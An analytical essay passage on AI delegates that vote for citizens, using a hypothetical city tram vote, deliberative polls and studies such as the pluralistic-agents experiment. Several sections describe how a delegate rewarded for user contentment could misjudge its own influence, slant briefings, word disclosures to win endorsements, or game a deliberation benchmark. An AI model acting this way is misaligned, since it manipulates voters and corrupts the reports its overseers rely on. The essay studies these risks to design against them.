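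From 2010, Oregon's citizens' initiative review brought together panels of about two dozen randomly chosen voters to study a ballot measure for several days. Each panel questioned campaigners and experts, then wrote a page for the official pamphlet that goes to every household. John Gastil, Katherine Knobloch and colleagues studied the first panels and found that reading the page about a measure for longer prison sentences made voters less likely to support the measure. It passed anyway, and many voters hadn't heard of the panel.

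The Oregon result shows that independent information can shift opinion too. But the panel doesn't record citizens' views or earn a reward for agreement, and the public can see who chose the facts. The drawback is that panels are slow. A city with 50 votes a year would need about 1,200 panel members, each serving for several days. Many issues would go without a panel, and voters would probably turn to a chatbot for those.

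### The pluralistic-agents study

Anthis and colleagues provide the best available evidence on how people feel about giving input to an AI and leaving the rest to it. Their 746 US participants tried three ways of dividing an AI safety budget, each on a different topic.

In direct discussion, the participant joined a group chat with four AI agents, each playing a different person, and another AI called the Policy Writer. The participant and the agents spoke for three rounds, and the Policy Writer proposed a budget after each round. In the pluralistic-agents process, an agent asked the participant an opening question and two follow-ups, then took their place in the same kind of group chat. In the baseline process, the Policy Writer interviewed the participant just as briefly, read four interviews with simulated people, and wrote the budget alone. Gemini 3.6 Flash ran all the AI roles.

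When participants compared the three processes at the end, they rated their satisfaction with direct discussion at 7.6 out of 10, the agents at 6.9 and the single AI at 6.1. The researchers also report that the agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the fairness gap. The table shows each process's advantage over the single AI in standard deviations. The last column is the agents' advantage divided by that of direct discussion, except for fairness, where it is the researchers' own figure.

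| Measure | Agents | Direct discussion | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Ratings during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The 68% is therefore the most favourable of three possible figures for satisfaction. The fairness result is stronger because the difference between the agents and direct discussion was small enough to be due to chance. Participants generally thought their agent had represented them accurately. Some still disliked being left out, and one wrote, "it felt like I had no agency in the discussion despite the short interview".

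The study can't show that one-way input caused the single AI's low score. Participants stopped giving input after the interview in both AI processes, so the difference between those two scores reflects something else, perhaps the value of having an advocate. Information also flowed back to participants in both processes. In the single-AI process, for example, the researchers told them to read the Policy Writer's reasoning as it drafted the budget. A test of one-way input would need a group that gave an interview and then saw nothing until after the final survey.

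Satisfaction is also weak evidence of accurate representation. In a separate experiment with simulated people, Anthis and colleagues compared each person's preferred budget with the one a group chose. The two budgets overlapped by 75.0% when the person's agent had joined the group and by 68.8% when it hadn't, so most of the match didn't depend on having an agent.

Across 5,947 simulated discussions, agents also had more influence if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, asked for specific numbers or spoke later in each round. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least. A listen-only delegate that only casts a vote avoids this inequality, because each vote counts the same however well an agent argues, but it also gives up the chance to find a compromise.

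### Correcting errors without reopening the loop

A delegate that never reports back can misrepresent someone for years. If it gets 10% of a voter's positions wrong and votes 50 times a year, it casts five votes against her wishes each year, and she has no way of finding out. Habermolt's low revision rate suggests that many people wouldn't check anyway, but those who would check lose the opportunity.

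A bare record of votes restores some of the voter's ability to correct her delegate. An entry such as "Tram line: voted against" contains no argument, and if the operator publishes it after the decision, it can't affect that vote, but she can still correct the delegate before the next one. However, she can only spot a mistake if she already has an opinion, which is least likely on new local questions. The record also doesn't show whether the delegate has misunderstood her reasons. If she opposes the tram because of its cost and the delegate thinks she dislikes public transport, it casts the right vote on the tram but may cast the wrong one on a cheap new bus route.

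Even a bare voting record may influence the voter who reads it. In experiments in Sweden, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and colleagues secretly altered people's answers to a political questionnaire, then asked them to explain their positions. Participants missed most of the changes and often defended views they hadn't expressed. A voter who reads that she voted against the tram may likewise conclude that she must oppose it. The operator could reduce this risk by asking for her view again before showing her the record.

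The delegate could help a citizen check the reasons for the vote by showing her own words from the interview beside it. This exposes her to much less of the delegate's language than a summary would. A selective quotation can still mislead, so showing her whole answer is safer.

An independent auditor can also look for errors without telling voters anything. The auditor reads a random sample of interviews, decides how each person would want to vote, and only then looks at what the delegate did. This order avoids the problem with Consult's reviewers, who saw the AI's answer first. A realistic estimate for checking 1,000 tram interviews is several days. It would take a little over five hours at the median speed of Consult's reviewers in the benefits consultation, 19 seconds per answer, but interviews are longer than consultation answers. The audit would estimate how often delegates misread people,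 but most of the misread voters would be outside the sample.

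## Which changes of mind a delegate should follow

The designs so far try to keep induced shifts in opinion out of a delegate's records or its reward. Many democratic theorists would object that people are supposed to change their minds during a democratic process. A voter may oppose the tram line only because she thinks a ticket will cost twice the true fare. If she learns the fare and now wants the line, a delegate that follows her baseline view will still vote against it, based on a mistake she has already corrected.

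### Preferences that people form together

Lazar and Manuali make this objection to AI proxies in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (2024). They complain that systems for predicting people's votes, as in the Brazilian experiment, treat preferences as "fundamentally static". The systems extrapolate from an initial survey without letting people update their answers. A designer could fix that by asking again, but this wouldn't give people the chance to change their minds by talking to someone who disagrees with them. Lazar and Manuali think such conversations lead to better-considered opinions and are also valuable for their own sake. People who come to see an issue from an opponent's side may find a compromise, or at least accept a result they voted against.

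This is a good argument against relying on frozen views, which also go out of date. It is a much weaker argument for a delegate that follows whatever opinions its own briefings produce, because a voter who changes her mind alone with a briefing hasn't talked to an opponent either. Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal decisions and use them to help citizens find information and discuss it with each other, a role closer to a blind adviser's than a delegate's.

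Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, also argue that people have to take part in deliberation themselves to benefit from it. They add that users may prefer validation to challenge, so their satisfaction can be a poor guide to how well they have deliberated. A developer who rewards a delegate for keeping users content would have the same problem.

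The best-known evidence that deliberation changes minds comes from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. A random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issue in small groups, questions competing experts, and then answers the questionnaire again. Fishkin and his colleagues found that average opinions often moved substantially and that participants knew more afterwards. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reports that across four large American polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. A delegate that learned its user's views before such a poll and never asked again would miss any change.

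### Representatives who shape the views they represent

Some theorists doubt that citizens have settled views for a representative to follow. Lisa Disch, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, argues that the usual demand for responsive representatives assumes that citizens settle their preferences before they engage with political institutions (Democracy Paradox, *Is Representation Democratic?*, 2022). Research repeatedly finds that preferences depend on context. *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (Disch, 2011) attributes the conflict between that finding and the demand for responsiveness to scholars' expectations rather than a failing of mass democracy. In her view, representatives help create the groups and interests they speak for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* likewise gives building constituencies and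 mobilising as examples of a representative's main activity.

This account fits the case of a new tram line well, because the 48% who favour the line without a briefing may have got their opinion from whichever campaign reached them first.

Disch still needs a way to judge representatives, because anyone who helps people form preferences can also mislead them. She uses "reflexivity", roughly how well the political system as a whole lets people question and contest what representatives claim on their behalf. A politician's speech in favour of the tram does fairly well by this measure, since opponents and journalists can hear it and reply. A briefing a delegate writes for one voter does badly, because nobody else may ever read it. Habermolt lets users contest what their agents say, but few have done so.

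In *Rethinking Representation* (2003), the Harvard political scientist Jane Mansbridge describes "anticipatory" representation, in which politicians act on what they expect voters to approve at the next election. Such politicians have an incentive to influence voters, much like a model trained on contentment, because they can gain by changing what voters will approve. Mansbridge doesn't reject this kind of representation, but judges it by the quality of deliberation across the whole system, including whether politicians educate voters or manipulate them.

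Mansbridge also describes "gyroscopic" representatives, who rely on their own judgement and respond little to rewards or punishments. She suggests a "selection model" (Mansbridge 2011), in which voters choose such people and replace them if necessary. An AI version would publish its principles and keep to them, and citizens would each pick a delegate whose principles they shared. Training would not reward the delegate for changing a citizen's mind, unless the company kept whichever versions retained the most customers.

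### The delegate as judge of its own influence

Suppose a delegate should follow changes of mind that come from better information and ignore those that come from slant. In the table, one briefing has the same total effect in two cities, but for different reasons.

| | Fare-led city | Slant-led city |
|---|---|---|
| Support without the briefing | 48% | 48% |
| Added by learning the true fare | 4 points | 1 point |
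| Added by slant | 2 points | 5 points |
| Support after the briefing | 54% | 54% |
| Support that should count | 52% | 49% |
| Right result | Tram passes | Tram fails |

Delegates that follow baseline views reject the tram in both cities, which is wrong in the fare-led city, while delegates that follow current views build it in both, which is wrong in the slant-led city. Measuring the total shift doesn't help, because a comparison with unexposed citizens shows a six-point shift in each city, and a penalty based on it would penalize both briefings equally.

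A delegate may have an incentive to misjudge whether a voter's change of mind came from learning, even though it wrote the briefing and has talked to the voter. If the delegates in the slant-led city report that only one point of the shift came from learning, the city rejects the tram and only the 46% who still oppose it are content. If they attribute the whole shift to learning, the city builds the tram and 54% are content. A model trained on contentment therefore scores eight points higher by misjudging its own influence. In the fare-led city, it has no such incentive, because an honest report already gets the line built.

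### When a model decides what is good for voters

Even without that reward, a model would still have leanings of its own. A delegate that sorts a citizen's changes of mind into improvements and mistakes does more than relay the citizen's views, and so takes on part of a trustee's role. *From Delegates to Trustees* compares how language models vote as delegates and as trustees. The researchers had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters, then gave their profiles to four models, all now old. The models voted on contested proposals, such as raising immigration, and on proposals where experts largely agree, such as requiring vaccinations for schoolchildren.

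As a delegate, the model predicted how each voter would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well a "yes" and a "no" would serve the voter. In one version, it gave each option a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods, and the researchers combined the scores as

*U = Σ αᵗ × uₜ*

where *uₜ* is the score for period *t*, counted from 0 to 5, and *α* sets the weight of the future. The vote went to the option with the higher total. With *α* close to 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present. In another version, the model gave one short-term and one long-term score for each option.

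The researchers also asked each model for its own opinion of every proposal, without mentioning a voter. The table shows how often votes on contested issues matched that opinion, with the trustee's votes weighted towards the long term.

| Model | As delegate | As trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

On immigration, average support for an increase rose from 59% to 92%, but the change varied widely among voters. Votes on behalf of Republican profiles matched the model's opinion 19% of the time under the delegate and nearly 62% under the trustee. The match rate fell from 92% to 86% for Democrats and rose from 54% to 76% for people earning under $50,000.

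When experts agreed, the trustee usually moved towards their view. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. The exception was GPT-4o mini, whose votes on tariffs and genetically modified food changed with the wording.

The researchers present this as a trade-off between expert knowledge and bias, but their results don't show that the trustee can tell the two apart. Every model's own opinion matched the experts' on the consensus issues. A single tendency to move towards the model's own opinion could therefore explain both what looks like good judgement on vaccines and what looks like bias on immigration. The voters were also invented, so nobody could say whether the trustee had served them well. The study didn't ask models to judge changes of mind, but it gives reason to expect them to approve most readily of changes towards their own opinions.

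### Asking the citizen to label the change

The citizen could instead label each revision "my agent got this wrong" or "I have changed my mind", as Low and colleagues propose for Habermolt. The platform could then correct an error at once but hold a change of mind for further checks.

The labels don't distinguish voters persuaded by the fare from voters persuaded by the slant, because both can truthfully say they changed their minds. A voter may also choose the wrong label. Most people who wrote with slanted AI suggestions denied that the AI had influenced them. A voter who thinks she has always liked trams will say the agent got her wrong, and the platform will record the induced shift as a correction. Voters who never revise anything won't see the question.

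A developer could make the labels less reliable by rewarding the delegate for having few reported errors. The delegate would then score better by suggesting that the voter had changed their mind when it helped with a revision. The operator should therefore ask the question on a plain form that the delegate can't write or see.

### Waiting before a change counts

A waiting period relies on the hope that people remember what they learned after the effect of slant has worn off. Suppose the effect of the fare lasts and a fraction *r* of the slant's effect survives the wait. Support in the slant-led city is then

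*48 + 1 + 5r*

and the tram still wins unless *r* is below 0.2. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, about 40% of the effect survived for a month, which would leave support at 51%. In the 2026 follow-up, about 15% survived after five to ten months, which would leave it just under 50%. The wait might therefore have to last most of a year, and by then outside drift would have changed people's views too.

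This hope is doubtful, because much of the persuasion in the 2025 experiments came from facts, and the effect still faded. If voters forget the fare as quickly as the slant wears off, and 40% of each effect remains, support is 50.4% in both cities and the test can't distinguish them.

A delegate could also defeat the waiting period by sending a reminder just before it ends. To prevent this, the operator has to block all of the delegate's messages on the issue until voters have answered again. Even then, a city can't always postpone a vote for months.

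### Hearing the opposing case

In a deliberative poll, participants hear from both sides before they give their final answers. An operator could do the same with delegates by showing each voter the case against the tram before recording her new view. This works if opponents can expose the slant but can't dispute the fare. Support then falls to 52% in the fare-led city and 49% in the slant-led one, which is the right result in both.

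A persuasive opponent may instead lower support equally in both cities. If support falls by five points, both end up at 49%, and the fare-led city rejects a tram it has good reason to want. If it falls by only three points, both end up at 51%, and the slant-led city builds the tram. The test then measures how persuasive the opponent is and gives little evidence of why voters changed their minds.

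Whoever chooses the opponent can affect the result. A delegate could get its own shift counted by presenting a weak objection and answering it in advance. Letting the actual opponents write their case prevents this, but a small campaign may write badly or get its facts wrong. Independent editors don't fully solve the problem. Hewitt and colleagues point out that even in deliberative polls, experts have to select what goes into the briefing materials, and nobody can do that from a neutral standpoint.

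### Endorsement after disclosure

An operator could instead tell the voter how the briefing affected people and ask whether she stands by her new view. The message might explain that the briefing mentioned the low fare but left out two years of roadworks. If she still wants the tram, her delegate follows her new view.

This test respects the voter's judgement more than the others do, but she has to judge an influence that has already worked on her. Telling people afterwards that a writing assistant was biased didn't undo its effect on them. Bob, in Carroll and colleagues' example, would pass the test easily, because he would endorse conspiracy theories once converted. Enríquez and colleagues add that a system could be fully transparent about how it works and still manipulate people.

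People's impressions of a system are also weak evidence of how it affected their views. In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, participants rated DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 below the other models on most of these measures. Yet the researchers found no significant overall difference in how the models changed people's beliefs. A voter who endorses a change of mind because she enjoyed the briefing may be judging the writing fairly without providing useful information about how it influenced her.

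Voters are more likely to endorse a change of mind if the disclosure says "this briefing gave you new information about fares" than if it says "this briefing was slanted." If the developer rewards the delegate for endorsements, it will learn to write disclosures that elicit them. An independent author doesn't have this incentive, but can only disclose a slant that someone has detected, and accidental slants often go unnoticed.

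### Comparison with human deliberation

The last proposed test is whether an AI system moves people in the same direction as a deliberative poll would. Hewitt and colleagues built their benchmark from the four American polls, held between 2019 and 2023 with 393 to 962 participants each. It covers 65 proposals on 12 topics, including taxation, energy, voting rules and how chatbots should behave. The test is appealing because people can agree on a fair way to form opinions even when they disagree about which opinions are right.

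The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each of them a topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed the topic with the model, for ten minutes on average. The rest, the control group, talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade anyone, so the experiment is closer to a delegate's ordinary work than most persuasion experiments are.

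| Measure | After talking to a model | After a deliberative poll |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the spread of opinions (standard deviation) | Up 0.10 to 0.11 | Down 0.13 |
| Change in the gap between Democrats and Republicans | Up 0.03, consistent with chance | Down 0.31 |

About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on general political questions and 1.30 on questions about chatbots, though some of that movement occurs simply because people answer inconsistently when asked twice. The average change on each proposal tended to go in the same direction as in the polls. If there were no real link, an association this strong would appear about 2% of the time for the political questions and 1% for the chatbot questions. The control group showed no significant association.

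That is encouraging, but the control group was only a third as large as the discussion group, so a real association would have been harder to detect there. Unlike the polls, the models didn't bring people closer together. The spread of opinions increased, though the increase wasn't clearly different from the control group's. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell users what they want to hear more than human opponents do, but they haven't tested this explanation.

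For a delegate, the benchmark's main weakness is that it compares average changes in opinion but not their causes. If a deliberative poll would raise support for the tram from 48% to 52%, the briefings in both cities move opinion in the right direction and by the same amount. A model could also match the polls on most proposals while strongly promoting its maker's interests on one. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences individually, especially those that would benefit the model's maker.

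They also warn against training a model to match the benchmark. A model rewarded for reproducing the polls' results could learn which way opinion moved on each proposal and push people in that direction with slanted arguments. It would get a high score without giving anyone a chance to deliberate. A model that told people something important that the polls' participants never heard would lose points.

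New proposals have no earlier poll to compare with, and old polls go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration partly because the relevant facts had changed within a few years. A city could hold its own poll on the tram, but with 500 participants, the margin of error for final support would be about 4.4 points, too large to reliably distinguish 52% support from 49%.

### Telling voters the fare without the slant

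The two cities differ in what changed people's minds, so an operator can tell them apart by varying what people read. Besides the unexposed group, it could send another randomly chosen group only a plain statement of the fare. Support in that group would be 52% in the fare-led city and 49% in the slant-led one. In the fare-led city, where support is two points from 50%, the operator again needs about 4,900 people in the group to be reasonably sure which side has the majority. In the slant-led city, where support is only one point from 50%, it would need more than 16,000 of the city's 100,000 voters.

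The effects may not add up as they do in the table. Suppose the fare alone adds four points and the slant alone adds one, but together they add six, because some voters change their minds only after reading both. The fare then accounts for four points if the operator counts it first and five if the operator counts the slant first. Sending the fare on its own at least shows how people would vote if they knew the price and had read nothing from the delegate.

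The group's answers still don't show which individual voters learned something. To find out, the operator could send everyone the plain statement, ask for their views, and only then let the delegates send their briefings. Each delegate would follow an opinion its citizen formed knowing the correct fare, and nobody would have to judge the change afterwards.

Someone independent of the delegate has to write the statement, and even an accurate statement is slanted if it omits the roadworks. A statement also can't take the place of arguing with opponents, which Lazar and Manuali value, though the operator could hold a public debate before asking people for their views.
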